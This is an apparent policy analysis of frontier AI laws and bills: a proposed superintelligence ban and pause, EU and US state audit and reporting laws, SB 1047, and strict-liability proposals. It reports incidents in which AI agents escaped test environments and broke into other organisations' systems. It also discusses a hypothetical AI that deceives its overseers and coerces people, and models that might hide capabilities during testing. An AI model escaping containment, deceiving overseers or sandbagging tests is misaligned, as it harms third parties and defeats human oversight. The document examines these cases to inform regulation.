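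"Fully staffed" is a poor condition for ending a pause. Large government departments nearly always have vacancies, so a literal reading might keep the pause in force forever. A court would more likely accept a department with enough people to do its job, but the bill could avoid the dispute by naming the posts that must be filled. A president could also use the condition to end the pause early, by hiring quickly and issuing weak rules, or to prolong it by leaving posts empty.

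Some progress would continue during the pause. Companies could improve small models, partly by training them on the outputs of existing large ones, and could use more computation for each answer from existing models. Unless the bill counts the planned size of a run, a developer could also train a large model up to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, save the weights and continue when the pause ended.

### One developer's route to release

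Take a company that wants to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. The run needs

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP

which is about five times the threshold. On 20,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed, it would take 74 days.

Once the pause ends, the company must get a charter from the department before it can build or sell advanced AI. Similarly, a federal office must charter a national bank before it opens, and examiners inspect the bank for as long as it operates. Stan's account suggests that the charter requirement would also apply to companies that only sell a large model they trained earlier. An existing chatbot might therefore stay on the market during the pause but disappear afterwards if the department refused its maker a charter. Tom's Guide does not expect the bill to prohibit every existing chatbot automatically.

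The company must next submit a pre-development plan. Roll Call reports this requirement but does not describe what the plan must contain. It might resemble the application for a training permit in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft. The plan's contents matter less than whether the department must approve it. If it must, the bill requires a licence for every large training run. If the company only has to file the plan, the charter serves as the licence, and a chartered company could start training the day after it files. Roll Call mentions "final approval" only for public deployment, which comes later. Tom's Guide says companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, which a charter could provide.

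Relying on the charter would avoid a separate 60-day review for a 74-day run. Officials would judge the company once and then trust its plans, which is reasonable for a developer with a good safety record but risky for a new one.

During training, the department would monitor the model for dangerous abilities. This is one of the Sanders–Casar bill's clearest improvements on Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, which mostly applies at release. Suppose officials find on day 40 that the partly trained model breaks into other computers without being asked. The department could supervise the removal of that ability, but removal is hard. Developers can train a model to refuse, though someone who has the weights can often reverse this with a little more training. They could instead filter the training data and start again, which would waste 40 days of computing. With either method, a model that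 then fails a hacking test might have lost the ability or might only be hiding it.

The company needs the department's approval before releasing the finished model to the public. The sponsors' press releases mention no deadline for the decision and no appeal. The Center's 2024 draft had both, and they would help here. Without a deadline, an official could block a model indefinitely by not making a decision.

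Tom's Guide reports that, after release, the department could still order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet, modify them or make them inoperative. A company cannot obey such an order once it has published a model's weights, so the department would have a strong reason to refuse approval for the most capable open models.

The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Planning for this makes sense, but a system that could disempower humanity might also be able to stop officials from switching it off. The earlier monitoring and shutdown powers are therefore more likely to be useful.

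The sponsors do not specify in their releases who could change the 10^25 threshold or the definition of superintelligence. The Hawley bill leaves such changes to Congress, while the Center's draft leaves them mostly to an agency. A middle course between the two would suit this bill, because a fixed threshold would soon cover ordinary commercial models, while an agency with complete freedom could turn a temporary pause into a permanent ban on much smaller models.

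### Prison, dissolution and forfeiture

A person who breaks the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Sanders and Casar would apply the penalties to anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the ban or the pause. Tom's Guide reports a narrower scope, with prison for "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who violate the law recklessly.

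On that account, an executive who approved a forbidden run would be at risk, but a junior engineer who carried out the order might not. Sobel's bill could expose the engineer to a life sentence. The American approach looks fairer, although much would depend on the meaning of "decisionmaker". In a large laboratory the head of a small team may decide how long a run continues, while the chief executive never sees the number. The reference to unaffiliated individuals would cover someone who works alone, perhaps with stolen weights. (The ban also extends to acquiring or distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide.)

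Recklessness is easier to prove than intention or knowledge, though American courts usually require proof that the defendant was aware of the risk, unless a statute provides otherwise. Attempts are harder to prosecute, because federal law normally requires an intention to commit the crime. To convict an executive of attempting to build superintelligence, prosecutors would probably have to prove that the executive meant to build it.

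Companies face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Tom's Guide describes a milder penalty, the loss of authorisation to operate. The difference is large for a company with other businesses. Google could still run its search engine and sell advertisements without permission to develop AI, whereas dissolution would end the whole company and harm shareholders and employees who had nothing to do with the offence.

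"Charter" can also refer to two documents. American companies are usually formed under a charter from a state such as Delaware, whereas the bill's charter would be a federal permission to work on advanced AI. Cancelling the federal charter would be a natural power for the department, but cancelling a state charter would presumably require a court, and the statute would have to explain what happened to the company's debts, contracts and subsidiaries.

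Dissolution also leaves little room to correct mistakes. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice over its work for Enron, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had told the jury it could convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then Andersen had almost no business left. A court applying the Sanders–Casar bill should delay dissolution until the company has finished its appeals, though it could still stop the dangerous work immediately.

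The sponsors' releases also use stronger wording for companies than for people. An individual faces "not more than" 20 years, so a judge can choose a lighter sentence, but entities "shall be subject to" the corporate death penalty. If that means dissolution is compulsory, a company that passed the 10^25 threshold by miscalculating could face the same punishment as one that secretly built superintelligence. Prosecutors might then ignore smaller breaches. The British bill's fines give a court more choice.

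Tom's Guide reports that the government could also take intellectual property and assets connected with a violation. For an AI company, this might include code, patents and model weights. A forfeited superintelligence would belong to the government unless the department destroyed it. The ban covers any "person or entity", but American courts usually presume that "person" does not include the federal government, and it is unclear whether "entity" does. The sponsors should state expressly that the ban applies to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Sobel's bill covers their British equivalents by binding the Crown.

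### The 2026 incidents

Sanders and Casar present the bill as a response to AI security incidents. Sanders's office points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped control and broke into other companies' systems. The best known is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI. According to the office, more than 1,000 agents took part in the wider episode and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, one of which read, "We should obey collective." MeriTalk reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that the system had also entered four other publicly available services.

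In three incidents at Anthropic, Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by outside evaluators and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. At Meta, a misconfigured test gave a model internet access, and the model hacked another company.

These incidents are good evidence that AI can cause harm before release and that companies do not always contain it. They support monitoring during development much more strongly than a permanent ban on superintelligence. The models that broke into computers did not exceed humans in most domains, and two of the three companies could have prevented the trouble by setting up their tests properly. A pause on new training might not have prevented the incidents, since a company could keep testing models it had already trained. The most relevant parts of the bill are the precursor rules on cyberattacks and the department's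 power to disconnect a system.

The sponsors have a better argument for the ban itself. Companies that fail to contain today's agents would presumably find it harder to contain more capable ones, and a mistake with superintelligence might be impossible to reverse. Whether that justifies a permanent ban depends on whether anyone can develop reliable methods of control. A ban that Congress could lift once such methods were proven would address most of the concern, though supporters might reply that Congress can repeal any statute anyway.

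Sanders's office also quotes promises by Meta and OpenAI to stop development if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely, and a similar commitment Anthropic made in 2023. Each company kept the right to decide when that point had arrived. The bill would replace their judgement with a fixed compute threshold and the decisions of a federal department.

### Supporters, critics and the new Congress

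Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not take the gamble. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself and not for Google, told the sponsors that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. These few endorsements are weak evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

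Even some groups that worry about AI disagree with the bill's approach. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with pushing Congress to act but wanted something "more measured". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on such an agreement.

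Other members of Congress backed milder measures. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which NIST would publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, Common Dreams reported. The two representatives went further in November with the American AI Security Act, which would require reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that in September ten House members from both parties also asked their leaders to speed up existing AI oversight bills. They cited agents that had escaped from controlled environments, the same incidents that led Sanders to propose a ban.

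In a speech to the United Nations the day before the bill's introduction, Trump promised to encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in". He also announced that government documents would use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. The renaming would not widen the bill's ban, since courts follow a statute's own definition, but it could confuse voters about what Sanders wants to prohibit.

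The debate does not divide neatly by party. In September, Sanders attended a conference on AI with Republicans, including Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Several possible Democratic candidates for president in 2028 have chosen less drastic policies. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Maryland Governor Wes Moore announced his own plan for regulation.

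The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026 and, like the testing bills, will probably lapse in January 2027. Its sponsors had said it should be a top priority if Democrats won both houses, which they did in November. They could easily reintroduce it, but it would still be hard to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto this one until his term ends in January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which would require many Republican votes and nearly all Democratic ones.

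A compromise that kept the monitoring and release approval but dropped the permanent ban would be more likely to become law, though Trump might veto that too. Some supporters do not think they have time to wait for a different president. In late November the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban and said action "can't wait until 2027", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had recently warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.

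## Laws that require audits and reports instead of licences

The legislatures that have passed laws on frontier AI have chosen reports, published safety plans and audits over bans and licences. The European Union passed the first of these laws, followed by California, New York and Illinois. They all let a developer start a training run whenever it likes, so their value depends on what officials learn and what they can do about it afterwards.

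### The EU's rules above 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is unusually weak for its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for instance because it has very many users.

The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking its safeguards, and must reduce any systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Developers of models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

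The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will pass it. Suppose the two weeks begin on the first day of a run on 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed. By the time the notice is due, the cluster has done

4 × 10^19 FLOP per second × 1.21 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The run is now at almost five times the threshold, and the company has broken no rule, because the AI Act requires notification but not permission. Slow or short-staffed officials would delay the run under a licensing law, but not under the AI Act. If the Commission rejects a developer's claim that its model is harmless, the duties apply, but training can still continue.

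If a developer's documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to fix the model, restrict its sale or recall it. The maximum fine for refusing access is the same as for breaking a duty. It is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any developer with turnover above €500 million.

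The Act's requirements depend on a connection to the European market, so a company that trained a huge model in Texas and used it only for its own research there would probably have no obligations to the Commission.

### Three American states, one pattern

California's SB 53 requires large AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers, as Nolan (2025) reported in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*. Illinois modelled its law on SB 53, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The firm points out that these two laws and New York's RAISE Act cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world.

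California signed two more laws on 9 September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with auditors and place no duties on developers.

| Law and start date | Trigger | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (fines since 2 August 2026) | General-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
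| California SB 53 (1 January 2026) | Model above 10^26 FLOP; stricter duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (1 January 2027) | As in California | Similar, but incident reports within 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
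| Illinois SB 315 (1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028) | As in California | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 813 (1 January 2027) | An auditor seeks state designation | Designated auditors report annually; developers need not hire one | Government Operations Agency | No fine; an auditor can lose its designation |
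| California AB 1405 (signed 9 September 2026) | An auditor joins the state register | Meet standards of independence, transparency and integrity | The agency that keeps the register | None for developers |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. However, the definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. California's SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it to California unless the agents' behaviour met a separate test for models that deceive their developer.

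The fines are tiny for the companies concerned. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, a $3 million fine is 0.006% of that revenue, compared with the EU's 3%. The public cannot sue either. The Illinois and New York laws expressly rule out private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, while California lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. These laws therefore rely heavily on publicity, because a company that publishes a safety plan and then ignores it risks embarrassment. In Illinois, a materially false statement about compliance is also a violation unless the company made it in good faith, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

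### What the Illinois auditor checks

Illinois's main addition is a yearly audit, in which a large developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it complies with its own safety framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit as a significant new obligation with no equivalent in California or New York. According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. The developer must keep the full report for the life of the model plus five years.

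An audit of this kind can show that a company broke its promises, but not whether the promises were adequate. Suppose a developer's framework allows release if a model fails to design a working bioweapon in 20 attempts. The auditor can confirm that the company followed this rule, even if a sensible tester would have made 2,000 attempts. The audit would also be easier to pass with a vague framework than with strict, specific rules, which gives developers an incentive to keep their frameworks vague.

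Illinois also planned for a federal law. Its emergency management agency must list federal rules that are at least as strict as the state's, so that a developer can satisfy both by complying with the federal ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### California's voluntary auditors

SB 813 began in 2025 as a bill that would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops the immunity. A court hearing a claim for harm may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

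The state will designate auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations". The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and the procedures for removing a bad auditor. An auditor may accept reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment must not depend on the result. The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

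The law states that nobody has to hire one of these organisations to develop or deploy AI. The office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework. Still, a developer that expects lawsuits has some reason to get a good audit, and the state will already have approved auditors if it later makes audits compulsory.

### Licensing the auditor

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, would require federal licences for auditors of frontier AI, but not for training runs. Like the state laws, it would apply when a model exceeds 10^26 operations and annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Unlike Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, the draft specifies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the operations total.

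To get a licence, an independent verification organisation would submit a plan to the director of the federal testing centre, CAISI, setting out its benchmarks, its methods and how it would keep them up to date. The director could approve the plan only after finding every part of it adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. A developer would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year of the law passing and have an audit every six months. The verifier could demand unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff.

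The verifier would also judge whether the company's safety framework is good enough, which fixes the main weakness of the Illinois audit. The test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage to property. Suppose a model promises $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster:

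1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

The model passes on a simple reading of the test. If the probability of harm were 3%, the expected harm would be $30 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can currently estimate such a probability to within a factor of three, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree. The test also allows a large profit for the developer and its customers to offset a risk to people who never agreed to it.

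One argument for this design is that private verifiers can pay experts market salaries, which CAISI struggles to do on $10 million a year. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praises a later bill's version of the design because competing verifiers can improve their methods without waiting for Congress, and the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails. The design is also faster because a verifier can work while the training run continues.

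The verifier's power is limited in the same way. If it finds a new problem between audits, it must report to the director within seven days, and the developer has another seven days to respond. Within 21 days of the verifier's report, the developer must describe the corrective steps it has taken, "if any". A developer that reported taking none would apparently comply with the audit rules, though it might be breaking its own framework, which the draft requires it to follow. If the verifier finds a breach of the audit rules that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the breach to the Attorney General, who can seek an injunction.

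The maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day, the sum that Hawley and Blumenthal's bill sets as the daily minimum.

### When the developer chooses its inspector

The developer would choose the verifier and presumably pay it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings later failed. Verifiers would have far fewer potential clients in frontier AI than rating agencies had in banking, so they would have even more reason to avoid upsetting one. Competition between verifiers, which Fathom counts as a benefit, could push them to be more lenient as well as more inventive.

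The drafters saw the problem and included several safeguards:

- Verifiers must disclose their funding and check their own leaders and staff for ties to the industry.
- Each report goes to the director, and a senior official of the verifier must sign it and certify that it omits nothing material.
- The director can order an extra audit to check another verifier's findings.
- The director must revoke a licence if the verifier loses its independence, or if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough.

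These are useful, but they do not stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a milder one at the next audit. The director could perhaps ban this by regulation. It would be better for the director to assign verifiers at random, much as the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft would have chosen its panels of judges, and to pay them from a levy on developers.

The draft also gives licensed verifiers immunity from lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection few firms might apply, because one catastrophe could cost more than any auditing firm is worth. But the immunity removes one of the main pressures that keep ordinary auditors careful, and leaves the risk of losing their licence as the main pressure on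 verifiers.

Timing is another weakness. The government would have 60 days to set up the centre and three more months to appoint its director. The director would then have about seven months to write the rules and license verifiers before developers had to hire one. The audit rules lapse after three years, which would leave time for four rounds of audits, at months 12, 18, 24 and 30, if everything started on time.

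A confidentiality clause might undermine even those, because it bars any government from using information that a company gives the centre about an activity to regulate that activity. A developer could argue that this covers its audit reports. A court would probably give priority to the more specific enforcement rules, but the drafters should have added an exception.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

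Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out two checks. A large developer would need an annual audit of its compliance with its own framework, as in Illinois, and neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. Only a "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is adequate. A laboratory that spent $30 billion but had only $4 billion in revenue would be exempt from the second check, although its models might be among the most capable in the world.

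The bill gives officials 180 days to write the licensing rules, a deadline missing from the June draft. It also protects a verifier's licence if the developer ignored the verifier's warning of a failure. However, officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, which is a fault because better algorithms will probably let developers build dangerous models with less compute. The ratchet in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft had the opposite fault.

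According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, the new bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could then stop a training run without making every developer apply for a licence, but officials would have to spot the danger in time, probably with a verifier's help.

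### Would federal law replace the state laws?

Under the June draft, federal law would override some state AI laws for three years. States could not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model, but they could keep general laws and rules on what happens once a model is deployed. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says the draft would not override laws such as SB 315. That is hard to reconcile with the text, which defines development to include training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy, both central subjects of the state safety frameworks. The states would probably keep some of their rules on deployed models and lose much of the rest.

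Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. It also reports that Brad Carson, the president of ARI, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". On the other side, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses. That objection is weak against laws whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, but stronger against the many other state AI laws.

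Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, states could not create "new substantive obligations" for developers to disclose risks, report incidents or hire outside auditors. The state frontier laws cover these same areas, so the bill's effect on them depends heavily on whether "new" exempts laws already in force. On 19 November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would keep stricter state laws and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the revised bill would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors, and that Trahan may advance it without Obernolte. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

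### The White House accord

The weakest arrangement is the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. It calls for an outside auditor or evaluator, much as the Illinois rule does, but has no compute threshold, enforcer or fine. A company that dismissed its auditor would not breach any duty under the accord. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, but it would first have to show that the promise was specific enough to mislead customers. The accord is still useful if it gets companies used to outside checks before a law requires them.

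### No licence to train as of December 2026

As of 2 December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require developers to hold a licence before starting a large training run. Britain has no equivalent of the European or US state laws for frontier developers, and Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI statute.

China comes closest to requiring official approval. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion, and officials can in practice delay a launch. But the rules exclude research and development that does not reach the Chinese public, so companies there, too, can train a model without a licence.

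## Civil liability: California's SB 1047 and the proposals for strict liability

Civil claims can compensate people hurt by a developer's model, whereas audits and reports only give officials information about what the developer is doing. Victims can sue without waiting for an official to enforce a licence or bring a criminal charge. They also need less proof than a prosecutor does, normally only enough to show that their claim is more likely true than not. If a court thought it 70% likely that a developer's carelessness had caused an accident, it would order the developer to pay damages but could not convict it of a crime.

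Damages work badly when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for. A company worth $200 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for a fifth of it at most, so it has little financial reason to consider the other four-fifths when it decides how much to spend on safety. If the disaster kills the claimants or stops the courts from working, the company pays nothing.

### What SB 1047 required

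California came close to giving frontier developers a special duty of care. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the legislature passed it at the end of August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered fine-tuned versions of these models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million.

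The cost test would have weakened the bill over time. At the earlier example's price of $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million. If the price fell below $1.44, the same run would cost less than $100 million and the bill would not have covered it, though the model would be just as dangerous. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the $100 million threshold could have risen only with inflation.

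Under the bill, developers had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of similar gravity. The duty applied before any damage occurred, because the $500 million figure only described how severe the harm to be prevented had to be.

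Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model or using it for anything other than training and evaluation, the developer had to test it, and could not proceed if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The bill therefore covered internal use, which Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill does not.

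A court would have decided whether a developer took reasonable care by looking at the quality of its protocol, whether it followed the protocol, how rigorously it investigated the risks, and how its precautions compared with those of similar developers. The last factor is of little use if the whole industry is careless, but none of the factors would have been conclusive.

### The attorney general and the "licence"

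Only the state's attorney general could sue developers under the bill for breaking these duties. The fine was up to 10% of the market cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so a developer whose model took $200 million of compute to train could be fined up to $20 million and then up to $60 million. These fines applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent risk to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders. Victims kept their ordinary right to sue for negligence but gained no new claim. Eric He (2024) reports in *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark* that the sponsors discussed letting individuals sue but chose to concentrate on the most serious harms.

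The bill changed a good deal between its introduction and the final vote.

| | Introduced, February 2024 | Passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Developer decides whether it can rule out hazardous abilities and certifies this to the state; if it cannot, further duties apply, and an unreasonable risk bars training | Developer adopts a safety protocol and other precautions; no certificate |
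| Later paperwork | Annual certification to the technology department | Annual statement to the attorney general from a senior officer, the first within 30 days of release |
| Maximum fine | 10%, then 30%, of development costs excluding labour | 10%, then 30%, of the market cost of training compute |
| Court orders | Include full shutdown, and deletion after harm or an imminent risk | Injunctions and other appropriate relief; no mention of deletion |

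The August amendments also removed perjury as a penalty for a false certificate. According to the text on Legiplex, an intermediate version of the bill let a developer decide before training whether its model qualified for a "limited duty exemption".

Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose funders include Amazon and Apple, called the original bill a licensing requirement. This was an exaggeration, because the developer judged its own model and no official had to approve the certificate before training began. But the original bill did forbid training in some cases, and an executive who had to sign a sworn prediction about an untrained model might reasonably have wanted an official's approval first. The final bill required only a statement after release, which is much closer to a reporting duty.

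These concessions did not persuade the opponents. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, according to *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the final Senate vote as 30 to 9.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that it regulated models by their size instead of the risk of their use, so a small model in a dangerous setting would escape regulation while a large model doing harmless work would face strict duties. He also preferred federal regulation. He was right about small models, but that is a reason to add them to the law, not to leave out the largest. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26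 but has no general duty of reasonable care. That suggests the duty and its penalties were at least as much of an obstacle as the size test.

### Weil's argument for strict liability

SB 1047 would have let developers argue that they had been careful enough. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would remove that defence and make liability the main way of governing frontier AI. He argues for this in five steps in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024).

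1. Developers create risks that other people bear, and the usual remedy in economics is to make them pay. A tax suits carbon dioxide, because each tonne adds a measurable amount to the problem. Nobody can measure the risk from one decision in an AI laboratory, but people can usually trace an accident to a particular model, so lawsuits suit AI better than a tax.
2. Negligence law charges developers for only part of this risk. It requires well-established precautions, and no one knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. Frontier AI should therefore come under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. The law already holds people liable without fault for blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, the examples Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, uses.
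3. Strict liability still cannot make a developer pay for a true catastrophe, because the company would be bankrupt or the courts would have stopped working.
4. Courts should therefore charge for the risk of catastrophe earlier, by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse.
5. Developers should have to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. They would then pay for the risk as soon as they deployed a model, and a more cautious company would have to agree to insure it.

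The fourth step is the most original. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and, when it struggles to find volunteers, recruits them by deceit and coercion. It also deceives the people and the weaker AI system that are supposed to supervise it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The harm is limited, but the incident shows that the system will deceive its overseers, and the company could not have known that the failure would be this small.

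Suppose the jury finds that deploying this system carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is

$1 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $1 billion

Ordinary compensation of $10 million recovers 1% of that. To charge the developer for the rest of the risk it took, the court could award each of the hundred victims a further $10 million in punitive damages, which adds up to $1 billion. (Weil's own example uses a 0.2% chance and arrives at $2 billion.)

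This gives the developer the right incentive only if every equally risky deployment ends in a successful lawsuit. If one in ten does, the developer pays an average of $100 million for imposing a cost of $1 billion, and the award would have to be $10 billion to make up the difference. Few companies could pay that. Weil accepts that the system works poorly if such "warning shots" are unlikely.

American law would also have to change. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and a legislature could relax that rule for AI. The size of the awards is a harder problem, because the Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the constitutional right to due process. The award in this example is a hundred times the compensation. A statute that set out the formula in advance would give developers fair warning,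 but it could not override the Constitution. A legislature might do better to make the $1 billion a civil penalty payable to the state, though that would also face constitutional challenges.

### Guesswork, causation and hidden warnings

The awards would be very hard to predict. If one expert puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100, the same accident costs the developer either $100 million or $10 billion. Weil replies that every policy to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate like this, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed, whereas a regulator has to guess before anything has gone wrong. He is right that regulators face the same uncertainty, but they can order a precaution without having to set a dollar amount based on one of these estimates, as a jury in his system would.

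Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whose article Weil was answering, see liability as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, and worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil replies that strict liability would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise useful research directly. Strict liability would have this effect only if courts measure the risks roughly correctly. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes keeping negligence as the basis of liability and extending it. Developers would owe a wider duty of care where a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer, and courts would borrow the "malfunction doctrine" from product liability, which lets them infer a defect from the way a product failed. This would be a smaller change than strict liability,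 and judges could make it case by case.

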